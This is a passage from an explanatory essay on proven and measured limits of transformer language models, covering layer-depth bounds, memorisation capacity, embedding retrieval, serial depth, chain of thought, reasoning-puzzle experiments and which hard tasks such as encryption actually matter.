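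The bigger restriction is that the theorem covers only one layer, while GPT-2 small has 12. Peng and colleagues observe that their reasoning applies even to a plain lookup. After a long list of birthplaces, a single layer cannot reliably answer "where was Einstein born?" if the answer has to appear at the final question mark. That position doesn't yet contain Einstein's name, which is needed to pick out the right sentence. A second layer removes the difficulty, because the first can copy the name to the question mark and the second can then use it to look up the birthplace. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) proves a similar bound for one-layer state-space models.

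For transformers with more layers, Peng and colleagues again rely on unproved assumptions. They show that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve SAT with two variables per clause at every size, unless two classes of problems solvable with very little memory are the same. They describe such results as "mere warnings" that a task doesn't suit the design.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, gave the first proof of a limit for several layers that needs no unproved assumption. Their task is a chain of *L* lookups, each depending on the result of the one before. They prove that *L* layers cannot do it if *Hdp* is at most *n*^(2^(−4*L*)), where *n* is now the length of the prompt. The exponent is so small that no real model comes close to the sizes the theorem covers. For two layers it is 1/256, so with heads like those of GPT-2 small,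 the theorem takes effect only for prompts of about 10^1047 tokens or more.

With *L* + 1 layers, a very small transformer can do the whole chain, so on long enough prompts adding one layer helps more than adding a great deal of width. The theorem's proof relies on the fact that positions in these models cannot use information from later in the text. According to Chen and colleagues, a comparable bound for transformers without this restriction would be a breakthrough in circuit theory, where progress on specific functions is slow.

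### Facts stored per parameter

Scaling has a much more direct effect on how many facts a model can hold. The counting argument shows that a model cannot store more bits than its parameters contain, and training seems to fill only part of this space. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much by inventing up to 20 million people, each with a random birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and pronoun. These details amount to about 48 bits per person. Because they are random, no rule can shorten them, so a model can only memorise them.

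They trained models from scratch on short biographies of these people and used the models' accuracy to calculate how many bits each must have stored. Across a wide range of sizes and shapes, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters can store the facts about roughly four million of these people. Reducing each parameter to 8 bits after training did not reduce the storage, but reducing it to 4 bits cut the storage to 0.7 bits per parameter.

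How much a model stores also depends on its training text. In one test, one token in eight came from useful biographies and the rest were junk. The model saw each useful fact 100 times, but the junk cut the amount of useful material it stored by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token at the start reduced the loss to a factor of two. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a website's name could act as such a marker in ordinary training text.

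Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models of the GPT family on random data and got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed their method with its own models and got only about 0.8, so the amount depends on the model and how it was trained. The 2026 paper also warns that the most a model stored in an experiment is not an upper limit on what its design could store. Unlike the other bounds in this section, these figures are measurements, and a better training method could exceed them. The only proven ceiling is the number of bits in the parameters.

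The measurements still support useful predictions, because they agree that storage grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses this relationship to estimate the undisclosed sizes of models from how many facts they store. It also cites an estimate that storing everything in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters, so a much smaller model would have to look some of those facts up.

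### One vector per document

A common way to search documents is to turn each document and each query into a vector, a list of *d* numbers. The system scores each document by multiplying its vector and the query's vector entry by entry and adding up the results, then returns the *k* documents with the highest scores. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) ask how long the vectors must be if every possible set of *k* documents is the correct answer to some query.

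They scale all vectors to length 1 and require every document in the right set to score at least 2γ higher than any document outside it. Two queries with different answers must then be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around the queries don't overlap. These balls all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ, and comparing volumes shows that the number of possible sets is at most (1 + 1/γ)^*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions. The table gives the resulting minimum values of *d* when the gap 2γ is 0.2, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard.

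| Documents in the collection | Sets of 2 | Sets of 10 | Sets of 100 | Sets of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 81 | 713 | 6,177 |

Search systems for the web usually use fewer than 1,000 numbers per document, and the longest vectors in research have about 4,096. Some entries in the table are therefore beyond current systems, but only those for very large sets of documents. For pairs, the theorem requires very few numbers per document.

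The bound depends on the required gap between scores, and therefore on numerical precision as much as on the length of the vectors. In exact arithmetic, vectors of four numbers are enough to make every pair the answer to some query, no matter how many documents there are. One way is to give each document an angle *t* and the coordinates cos *t*, sin *t*, cos 2*t* and sin 2*t*, scaled to length 1. But with a million evenly spaced angles, some gaps between scores are around 10^−21, far too small to resolve at the precision real systems use to store numbers.

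Weller and colleagues also tested vectors in ideal conditions, without a language model, by using gradient descent to adjust them directly until every pair of documents was the top answer to its own query. With 100 documents, this took more than 18 numbers per vector, although the theorem requires only 4. Extrapolating from small experiments, they estimate that vectors of 1,024 numbers can handle about four million documents and vectors of 4,096 about 250 million. They conclude that no real retrieval model could do better, since real models also have to handle language. But the four-number construction shows that gradient descent can fail to find vectors that exist, so these results are evidence about learning and don't prove a limit on what vectors can represent.

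They then built a dataset called LIMIT from very simple sentences. For example, a document says that Jon likes apples, and a query asks who likes apples. The queries cover every combination of relevant documents within a small group. The best available retrieval models do badly on it. The theorem cannot explain these poor results, because it requires only about a dozen numbers per vector when each query has two right answers. The test reveals a weakness in how these models learn to assign vectors to documents, and a better training method might reduce it.

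The theorem's limit rises with longer vectors, but not with a larger network that produces vectors of the same length. The theorem does not cover systems that store several vectors per document or that read the query and document together.

### Steps between one token and the next

A class like TC0 describes how a limit grows but doesn't give a number for any actual model. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) give such numbers in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They count the longest chain of simple operations, each depending on the result of the one before, that a model can carry out between one piece of readable text and the next. They call this length opaque serial depth. A simple operation, for example, adds or multiplies two numbers, or applies a standard function to one number.

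A small network with one input, two layers of four units and one output shows how the steps are counted. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a parameter and replaces a negative result with zero, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second layer does four multiplications at once, adds the results in two rounds of pairs, and replaces a negative sum with zero, which takes four steps. The output takes one step to multiply and two to add. The total is nine steps, because operations that happen at the same time count as one step.

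Strictly, the definition refers to the shortest chain in any circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody knows how to find that circuit, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the steps in the network as built, which gives an upper bound. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bound is 4,490 steps for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters, but its bound is only about 2.6 times as high. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to that bound. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, has a bound of 4,096 steps despite having 91 billion parameters in total.

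Other designs can have much higher bounds, or none. If a model fed its internal numbers back into itself instead of writing a token, each repetition would add another full pass. A thousand hidden repetitions of the largest Gemma 3 model would allow almost 12 million steps. A recurrent network's depth grows with every token it reads, and a model with a lasting memory that people cannot read has no fixed bound. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), a follow-up with stricter rules about what counts as readable, likewise expects the number of steps to grow slowly as standard transformers get larger, but says it could grow a lot if developers switch to hidden reasoning.

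This bound specifies a system and a resource but no task. It also allows a lot of computation. Merging 1,000 shuffles of five balls takes only ten rounds of a few operations each, well within the 4,490 steps of the smallest Gemma 3 model. To show from the step count that a model lacks an ability, somebody would have to prove that a particular task needs more than 11,662 sequential steps, no matter how many calculations run in parallel. Theorists cannot yet prove that TC0 and NC1 are different, so they are a long way from such a proof for any task that an ordinary computer does quickly.

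## Whether a bound on one pass limits a model that writes, searches and uses tools

A step count like opaque serial depth covers only the work between one piece of readable text and the next. But a whole answer can run to thousands of tokens, and the model takes in each token before it produces another. Sikka and Sikka nevertheless argue that the limited computation in one pass limits everything a model or an agent does.

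### From one pass to a whole task

Their argument starts with attention, which compares every token in the prompt with every other. If the prompt has *N* tokens and the model represents each one by *d* numbers, this takes about *N*²*d* operations, which they treat as the total for the whole pass. No machine can do a task correctly in fewer operations than the task requires, so they conclude that a model must fail at any task that needs more than *N*²*d*. They state as a theorem that if a prompt of *N* tokens contains a task of complexity *n*³ or higher, with *n* smaller than *N*, a model or agent will unavoidably hallucinate. They count a right answer reached by accident as a hallucination too.

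The proof relies on the time-hierarchy theorem, published by Hartmanis and Stearns in 1965, which shows that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. For example, some yes/no problems can be solved in about *n*³ steps but not in about *n*². The theorem's proof adapts the one for the halting problem. A program *D* takes the text of any program as input, runs that program on the same text for up to *n*² steps, and gives the opposite answer. No program that finishes within *n*² steps can therefore solve *D*'s problem. *D* itself needs somewhat more than *n*² steps because it also has to keep track of the program it is running.

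This theorem needs no unproved assumption, unlike arguments that assume P ≠ NP. But it shows only that hard problems exist, and the one it constructs is as artificial as the diagonal functions in the hallucination theorems. Showing that a particular task takes too long requires proving a lower bound for that task.

Sikka and Sikka's examples mostly lack such a bound. One is multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices (square tables of numbers) by the usual method, which takes *n*³ multiplications, but faster methods have existed since 1969. Also, a prompt that contains both matrices has at least 2*n*² tokens, so by their formula one pass performs at least 4*n*⁴*d* operations, far more than *n*³. That doesn't guarantee that a model can multiply the matrices, but this theorem can't rule it out.

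Their measurement of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct doesn't match the formula either. With *d* = 3,072 and a prompt of 17 tokens, *N*²*d* is about 890,000, but they counted about 109 billion operations. Nearly all of these come from applying the model's 3.2 billion parameters to each token, which takes about 6.4 billion operations per token even when the prompt is short.

We can use this figure to check whether a limit on one token also limits a whole answer. In Sikka and Sikka's first example, the model must list every string of *k* tokens from a given set. With two symbols and *k* = 10 there are 1,024 strings, which take about 10,240 tokens to write. At 6.4 billion operations per token, the model performs about 6.6 × 10^13 operations for a task that needs about 10,000 steps. The total grows with the length of the answer because each new token requires another pass. Sikka and Sikka acknowledge that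 the model writes one token after another, but say this isn't the same as carrying out the task. The task here is to write out a list, so it is hard to see what else carrying it out would involve.

A model can't finish a long enough list because it runs out of room in its context window, which is the most text it can handle at once. The largest context windows they mention hold a million tokens or more. A million tokens is enough for the list at *k* = 15 but not at *k* = 16. Counting such strings doesn't require the list, since the number for two symbols is 2^*k*, which takes a few multiplications. Yet they also say that a model can't correctly answer how many there are.

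They suggest that a model will always fail if given a task that needs more operations than it performs on the prompt. For the 17-token prompt, a task needing 200 billion operations would be enough. But the model passes that total after writing about 15 more tokens.

### Checking another agent's work

Sikka and Sikka also claim that agents cannot in general verify one another's work, because checking a task of complexity *n*³ or higher would take at least *n*³ steps. Their matrix multiplication example is an exception. To check whether *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, an agent can choose a random column *r* of zeros and ones and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes about 3*n*² multiplications. If *C* is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so 20 checks, each with a new random column, miss the mistake less than once in a million. For *n* = 1,000, all 20 checks take about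 60 million multiplications, while the usual way of computing the product takes a billion.

Some checks are hard. Sikka and Sikka give the example of proving that a delivery route is the shortest possible. They describe comparing it with every other route, though good solvers avoid doing so. Another example is showing that a large hardware or software design can never go wrong, where the number of states to examine can grow exponentially with the number of components. They rightly point out that this matters for agents that write software. Still, an agent that runs tests and catches most faults is useful even if it can't prove that none remain. They also accept that several models working together can achieve more than a single model can.

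Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, write a long chain of thought before they answer. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this removes the limit, though they call this an intuition and leave a rigorous analysis for later. They argue that each token still comes from a pass with the same amount of computation, and that a single reasoning step may need more than one pass provides. But every computation consists of small steps, so a model can in principle split a step that is too big. They also argue that reasoning models have far too few tokens for many complex tasks. The number of tokens a transformer writes does limit what it can compute, and theorists have worked out how its power depends on that number.

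### One written token for each step

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved that a transformer can carry out one step of a Turing machine for each token it writes. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells and a head over one cell. At each step, the head reads that cell, writes a symbol there and moves left or right, according to a fixed table of rules.

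A transformer has no tape, so in the proof it keeps a log of the Turing machine's steps. Each token records the symbol written, the direction of the move and the machine's new internal state. To compute the next step, attention adds up the past moves to find the head's position, then retrieves the latest token written when the head was there. That token gives the cell's current symbol, and the small network within a layer applies the table of rules.

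The table shows how a transformer's power depends on the number of tokens it may write after a prompt of length *n*. The last column relies partly on standard conjectures, such as that TC0 and NC1 are different.

| Tokens written before the answer | What becomes expressible | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Tracking five shuffled balls through lists of every length |
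| About log *n* | At most slightly more | Deciding whether a route connects two points in any network of one-way links |
| About *n* | Tracking the balls, and any other task that needs only a fixed amount of memory | Anything that needs much more than *n*² steps |
| Up to *n^k*, for any fixed *k* | Every problem in P | Everything outside P |

To track the balls through 1,000 shuffles, for instance, the model writes the current order after each one, so it only has to do one shuffle at a time.

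Merrill and Sabharwal also proved a bound in the other direction. In about *n*² + *t*² steps, ignoring factors that grow much more slowly, an ordinary computer can reproduce everything a transformer does while it reads *n* tokens and writes *t* more. Together with the time-hierarchy theorem, this gives a sound version of Sikka and Sikka's argument. If a transformer may write only about as many tokens as the prompt contains, there are problems solvable in *n*³ steps that it cannot solve at every prompt length. If it may write *n*² tokens, the bound rises to about *n*⁴ steps.

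*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved a similar result for circuits. A transformer with a fixed number of layers that writes *T* tokens can compute anything that a circuit of *T* gates can, roughly by writing one gate's output at a time. According to *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), two layers are enough. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) adds that a transformer with an unlimited chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine. It also mentions work on the minimum number of tokens that particular algorithmic problems require.

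All these results concern what a transformer can express. Merrill and Sabharwal use an idealized form of attention and a slightly altered design, and they point out that training may not find the parameters in their construction. They also note that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes may take too much computation in practice. Li and colleagues provide some evidence about learning. They trained small transformers on four tasks, including composing shuffles and working out the output of a circuit. On the tasks that seem to need many successive steps, models that did not write out their steps needed many layers or failed, while models that did needed only a few layers. But these models trained on large amounts of synthetic data made for the task, whereas a general-purpose model has to learn most of its methods from whatever text it sees.

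### Where reasoning models collapsed

Sikka and Sikka support their doubts about reasoning models with an experiment from Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave models four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and each made 25 attempts at each size. Claude and DeepSeek could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program checked every move, and one wrong move made the attempt a failure.

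| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Where accuracy was near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *N* disks to another peg, one at a time, with no disk on a smaller one | 2^*N* − 1 moves | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checkers Jumping | Swap *N* red and *N* blue checkers on a line | (*N* + 1)² − 1 moves | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry *N* actors and their agents without leaving an actor with a rival agent unprotected | Grows roughly in line with *N* | About 3 pairs (11 moves) |
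| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of *N* blocks | Grows roughly in line with *N* | About 30 blocks |

The reasoning models did better than ordinary versions of the same models on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds failed on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues take this as a sign of a fundamental limit.

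Sikka and Sikka describe the Tower of Hanoi as inherently needing exponential time. It needs exponentially many moves, but each one is easy to find. Every other move shifts the smallest disk, always in the same direction around the pegs, and each move in between is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disk in place. River Crossing has a much shorter solution, yet the models failed on it by the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that computational complexity alone does not predict how hard a puzzle is for a model. They suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and so appeared rarely in the models' training data.

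Giving the models an algorithm barely helped. For the Tower of Hanoi, this is good evidence that the models struggle to carry out steps rather than to find a method. But the algorithm for Checkers Jumping tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to search for the solution.

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the design of the tests was to blame for the models' failures, and credited the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The original study included unsolvable River Crossing puzzles, with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these from the revised paper, but the models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards anyway.

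Lawsen also argues that models stop because the answer is too long. At ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the token limit, so the limit can't explain the collapse at eight or nine disks. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that the models cut their answers short before reaching the limit, as one did "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some failures, but the program that checked the moves often found an early mistake. With ten disks, the first mistake typically came after about 100 of the 1,023 moves.

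When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models succeeded with very high accuracy, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. The test had few trials, and the program is a standard textbook example that the models had probably seen. Shojaee and colleagues reply that allowing tools would show nothing about reasoning, just as a teacher who makes students integrate by hand in an exam isn't looking for the answer. That is a fair reason to forbid programs in a study of reasoning, but not in a test of whether a system can do a task, because people will use the system with its tools.

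### Small errors over many steps

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue that failures on long puzzles come from mistakes in carrying out a plan. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. It then completes *t* steps with probability *p^t*, which falls to one half at

*t* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

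If errors are independent and a single error ruins the task, a model has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps when it gets each step right 99% of the time, 693 steps at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Small improvements in accuracy per step can therefore greatly increase the length of task a model can finish.

The same arithmetic can make a steady error rate look like a sudden collapse. Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so if the error rate per move is constant, it roughly squares the probability of success. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight disks. At a constant error rate, it would solve about 43% with seven disks, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten.

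Shojaee and colleagues object that accuracy also collapsed when they made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token. This shows that random choice of tokens isn't the main cause of the collapse, but the most probable token can also be wrong. A steady error rate still doesn't explain why River Crossing solutions go wrong after very few moves, or why Claude sometimes made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10.

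To test only how well models carry out steps, Sinha and colleagues gave them a list of words, each with a number. In each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Without written reasoning, even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake by turn 15 in more than half of the runs. The TC0 bound cannot explain these mistakes, because a few layers of threshold gates can add up a long list of numbers.

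The error rate also rose as the task went on. When the researchers put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models, including larger ones, made more mistakes in later turns. Reasoning models were not affected by earlier errors in this way. When models had to do all the steps in one reply, DeepSeek-V3, without a chain of thought, failed at four steps. Among the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. If errors are independent, the GPT-5 result implies about one error in 3,000 steps.

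Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took the Tower of Hanoi to 20 disks, which need 1,048,575 moves. Their system makes a fresh request to the model for each move and includes only the information needed for that move. It asks repeatedly until one answer is ahead of every other by *k* votes. If the right answer has probability *p* and there is a single wrong alternative, the right one wins with probability

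1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

With *p* = 0.99 and no voting, the chance of completing all the moves is about one in 10^4,577. A lead of three votes raises it to about 34%, and a lead of four to about 99%. The calculation assumes independent errors, so the system also discards badly formatted answers, which tend to contain other mistakes.

Meyerson and colleagues found that fairly small models without reasoning were enough. But the researchers had already divided the task into steps, and software outside the model passed the position from one request to the next. Voting also works only if the right answer is the most common one. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right, requiring a lead of four votes lowers the chance of a right answer to about 16%. The result shows that errors on individual steps need not limit the length of a task, but not that a model can find the steps for a task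 nobody has broken down.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) uses nine similar puzzles to test models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which have context windows of 400,000 and about a million tokens. At ten tokens per move, a full Tower of Hanoi solution fits in these windows for at most 15 and 16 disks, respectively. More than doubling the window adds only one disk, so the Tower of Hanoi is a poor way to measure the benefit of a larger token budget.

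### What tools and repeated attempts add

A bound on the model's own steps doesn't apply to a program it runs on an ordinary computer. The model has to write only the program, which the computer can then run for billions of steps. Writing out the 32,767 moves that solve the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi would take about 330,000 tokens, while the programs in Lawsen's test took fewer than 5,000. The model still has to write a correct program, which is harder when there is no standard method to copy.

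Web search lets a model use facts that its parameters don't store, and the model may also find a method or a finished program. Search helps little with a task that is hard only because it has many steps.

Repeated sampling helps when something can recognize a right answer, unless right answers are extremely rare. If one attempt in a million succeeds, 500 attempts give only a 0.05% chance of a right answer. This fits what Shojaee and colleagues found when they gave reasoning models and ordinary models equal token budgets. Extra attempts helped on smaller puzzles, but both kinds of model still failed on the largest.

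With all these additions, the only limits that remain are those that apply to every computer, and they apply equally to people who use computers. No model with a code interpreter can decide the halting problem for every program. The time-hierarchy theorem still holds if we count the computer's steps as well as the model's. Printing the Tower of Hanoi solution for 64 disks would take 585 years at a billion moves per second.

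### Varying the steps and the token budget separately

Researchers could better test whether the limit lies in the model, its error rate or its token budget by using a task that can grow one step at a time, such as tracking shuffled balls or keeping a running total. They would give the model the method, forbid tools at first, and measure how often it fails as they vary the number of steps and the token budget separately.

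If the token budget is the limit, a model that needs ten tokens per step and has 64,000 should start to fail at about 6,400 steps. Doubling the budget should move that point to about 12,800. If the model fails because of a steady error rate of one in 1,000 per step, its success rate should fall gradually, to about 90% at 100 steps, 37% at 1,000 and under 1% at 5,000. More tokens would then help only if the model used them to check its work.

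If failures instead begin at the same number of steps whatever the budget, and far more abruptly than a steady error rate predicts, neither the budget nor a steady error rate explains them. A bound on one pass would still not be the obvious explanation, because each step is as small at the end of the task as at the beginning. The design of *LEAD* (2026) would help to find the cause, because it supplies the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping and asks for the position after every move. Researchers can therefore distinguish a badly chosen move from a mistake in updating the position. Repeating the whole test with a code interpreter would then show which failures remain in the system that people use.

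## Whether the tasks proved hard are tasks that matter

A bound may apply to the whole system that people use, including its tools, and still rule out nothing that matters to them. For example, no computer can decide for every program whether it stops, but programmers work without such a method. Guerzhoy therefore says that anyone who repairs van Rooij and colleagues' proof by finding an unlearnable part of human behaviour should also argue that learning that part is interesting in itself.

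### Contrived and important tasks

A task is contrived if somebody chose it for its difficulty and it has no other use. A task is important if people pay to have it done or ordinary thinking depends on it. We can tell which it is by asking whether anyone wants the answer for its own sake, whether the hard inputs occur in practice, and whether an approximate answer would do.

| Task | Does anyone want the answer? | Do hard inputs occur in practice? | Would a rough answer do? |
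|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect chess on boards of any size | No, people play on 8 × 8 boards | No | Yes, it is enough to beat the opponent |
| Predicting text encrypted with a secret one-time pad | No | Yes, but rarely | No |
| Scheduling | Yes | Sometimes | Usually |
| Proving theorems | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Breaking sound encryption | Yes | Yes, almost always | No |
| Long-range prediction of chaotic systems | Yes | Yes, almost always | Sometimes |

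A task can be economically important without being necessary for thinking. Governments spend heavily on codebreaking, but nobody has to break a code to hold a conversation or plan a day. A machine that can't break codes may still think as well as a person.

By contrast, tracking moving objects is a common task, even though the shell game itself has little practical use. People follow cars through traffic and players across a pitch. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* proves that, with five or more objects, this is as hard as tracking shuffled balls. But people also lose track after enough swaps, so ordinary perception only requires tracking objects through a few of them.

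### Hard problems with many easy cases

Perfect play in chess on an *n* × *n* board provably takes exponential time, even if P and NP are equal, but players only want to win on the ordinary board. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength on that board from the rules alone.

Someone who encrypts a message with a one-time pad shifts each letter along the alphabet by its own random amount and never reuses those shifts. A five-letter encrypted text could stand for any of the 11,881,376 five-letter strings, because for each string exactly one set of shifts would produce that text. Without the shifts, the encrypted text reveals nothing about the message except its length. Guerzhoy considers predicting such text without the shifts neither a natural nor an interesting problem. An eavesdropper would like to recover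 the message, but no amount of computation would help because the encrypted text doesn't contain enough information.

Scheduling is important, and many versions of it are NP-hard. Suppose a workshop has ten identical machines and 1,000 hours of work, divided into jobs that take at most two hours each. Finding the schedule that finishes soonest is NP-hard in general, but giving the next job to whichever machine becomes free first produces a schedule at most 2% longer than the best one. Ten machines need at least 100 hours to do 1,000 hours of work. Under this rule, every machine is busy until the last job to finish has started, so that job starts by hour 100 and ends by hour 102. This guarantee doesn't carry over to flight schedules, because an airline also has to match crews, aircraft and airports.

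A rough answer is no use in proving theorems, because a proof with a gap isn't a proof. No program can decide for every statement of arithmetic whether a proof exists, and even finding a proof of limited length is NP-hard. But mathematicians choose which statements to work on. They prefer ones that connect with what they already know, and they can give up on a problem if they make no progress. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) cites several papers on language models that have resolved open conjectures. The hardness results imply that some statements are beyond every prover, but they don't identify which of those are useful.

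### Encryption

Encryption is different because its designers want the typical case to be hard. The key is random, so an attacker can't rely on getting an easy one, and an almost correct key usually produces gibberish. The smallest version of AES, the most common standard cipher, has 2^128 possible keys. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need more than ten trillion years to try them all.

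Cryptographers look for better attacks on a cipher by testing them on weakened versions. This version of AES scrambles a message in ten rounds, and Fluri and colleagues list the best known attacks on versions with fewer. At a billion steps a second, the attack on five rounds would take less than a thousandth of a second, the attack on six about 18 minutes, and the attack on seven about 20 trillion years. A computer a thousand times faster would still need 20 billion years for seven rounds, and the full cipher has three more. More computing power alone is therefore very unlikely to enable a model to break the full cipher.

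That conclusion assumes the cipher is secure, which nobody has proved for any practical cipher of this kind. Such assumptions are sometimes wrong. Fluri and colleagues gave five language models the source code of 191 encryption and related schemes, most of them entrants in competitions to choose US government standards. For 142 of the schemes, the researchers knew of no attack fast enough for the test. The models broke 14 of these at full strength. Ten of the breaks exploited mistakes in the code that came with the scheme, and two exploited gaps in its written specification. Only the other two, against SpoC and KINDI, exploited flaws in the design itself.

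SpoC skips a scrambling step when there is nothing to encrypt, and two requests to the system are enough to recover the whole key. KINDI's designers had published a proof that it resists a certain type of attack, but the proof relied on a false claim that only one encrypted text could lead to a given key. One of the models used that type of attack to recover the secret key. So even a proof about the very scheme people would use can fail if one of its steps is wrong.

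The bound also covers only one way of reading other people's secrets, which is breaking the encryption itself. An attacker can instead exploit a programming mistake, steal the key, or read the message before the sender encrypts it. Even if sound encryption is unbreakable, a more capable model may get much better at finding systems that are vulnerable in these other ways.

A model that fails to decrypt something hasn't necessarily reached a limit of computation. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that the models it tested could decrypt only text encrypted with methods common in their training data, and failed on arbitrary character substitutions. People solve substitution ciphers as a pastime, so that failure probably came from what the models had learned. A year later, the models in Fluri and colleagues' test broke between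 65% and 86% of the schemes with known practical attacks.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that even a superhuman AI can't violate the laws of computational complexity. They also count "I don't know" as a valid answer to a decryption request. A bound on decryption therefore rules out an ability without forcing the model to make up an answer.

### Chaotic systems

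A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow quickly. A simple example is repeatedly doubling a number between 0 and 1 and dropping the whole part each time. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. Each step doubles any error. If we know the starting number to within a billionth, we know nothing about the result after 30 steps, because 2^30 is about a billion. Measuring the starting number a thousand times more precisely gains only ten more steps.

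The main problem here is a lack of measurements, and a larger model can't compute digits that nobody measured. But Finzi and colleagues observe that a learner with limited computing power can still learn useful probabilities for a chaotic system. In the example, almost every starting number leads to a sequence that spends a tenth of its time between 0.3 and 0.4. Similarly, nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon a year from now, but past records give a good estimate of how often it rains at that time of year. That estimate is enough for an insurer, but not for someone planning an outdoor event on a particular day.

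### When an important task contains a contrived one

A hardness result for a contrived task still matters if an important task contains the contrived one. If we can easily rewrite every input of the contrived task as an input of the important one, as in proofs of NP-hardness, the important task must be just as hard on some inputs.

Working out what a program will do is an important task, since people who review software need to do it, and its hard inputs occur in practice. Merrill and colleagues turn each swap of two balls into a line of Python that swaps two entries of a list. A thousand swaps become a program of about a thousand lines, and anyone who can always say what the list contains at the end can track the balls. In real software, sorting routines and simulated card shuffles can also swap entries thousands of times, and one mistake is enough to give the wrong final order.

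The hardness therefore carries over, although the bound applies to a fixed number of layers in one pass. A model can avoid the bound by writing out the list after each line or by running the program.

Merrill and colleagues also prove that it is hard to work out a chess position from a list of moves, but this result is much weaker evidence about real games. Their proof starts from a specially constructed board with a black rook and four black queens side by side. It turns each shuffle into a fixed series of moves that rearranges these five pieces, and it ignores the rules for draws. Each move is written only as its starting and ending squares. Merrill and colleagues note that standard chess notation, which also names the piece, may make the task easier.

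*Chess-World-Model* (2026), a test based on ten million games, also gives only the two squares of each move, but every game begins from the ordinary starting position. We can therefore identify the piece on an occupied square without replaying the whole game. We look up the last move that ended there, then the last earlier move that ended on the square the piece came from, and so on back to the start. Castling, promotion and *en passant* captures need extra rules, but otherwise this takes one lookup for each time the piece has moved. After 40 moves by each player, the 32 pieces have moved an average of 2.5 times each. In the constructed games, the same five pieces may have to move thousands of times. A model may still lose track of a real game, but this theorem doesn't explain why.

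The rewriting also has to cover every way of doing the important task, because even if one method includes a hard step, another may avoid it. A delivery company, for example, can avoid finding the shortest route by settling for a slightly longer one.

### Predicting text that contains hashes

Predicting text seems to be an important task that includes some very hard ones. A cryptographic hash function turns text into a short string of characters, and its designers intend it to be easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Suppose someone publishes a list of hashes, each followed by the text it came from. The writer computed each hash from its text. A model that reads the list from left to right gets each hash before its text, so it would have to reverse the function to predict the text reliably.

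Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, uses this example to argue against the idea that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. He makes the same point with a list that gives the product of two large primes before the primes themselves. The writer can easily multiply the primes, but a model predicting the list has to factor the product. In both cases, predicting the next token takes much more ability than producing it did.

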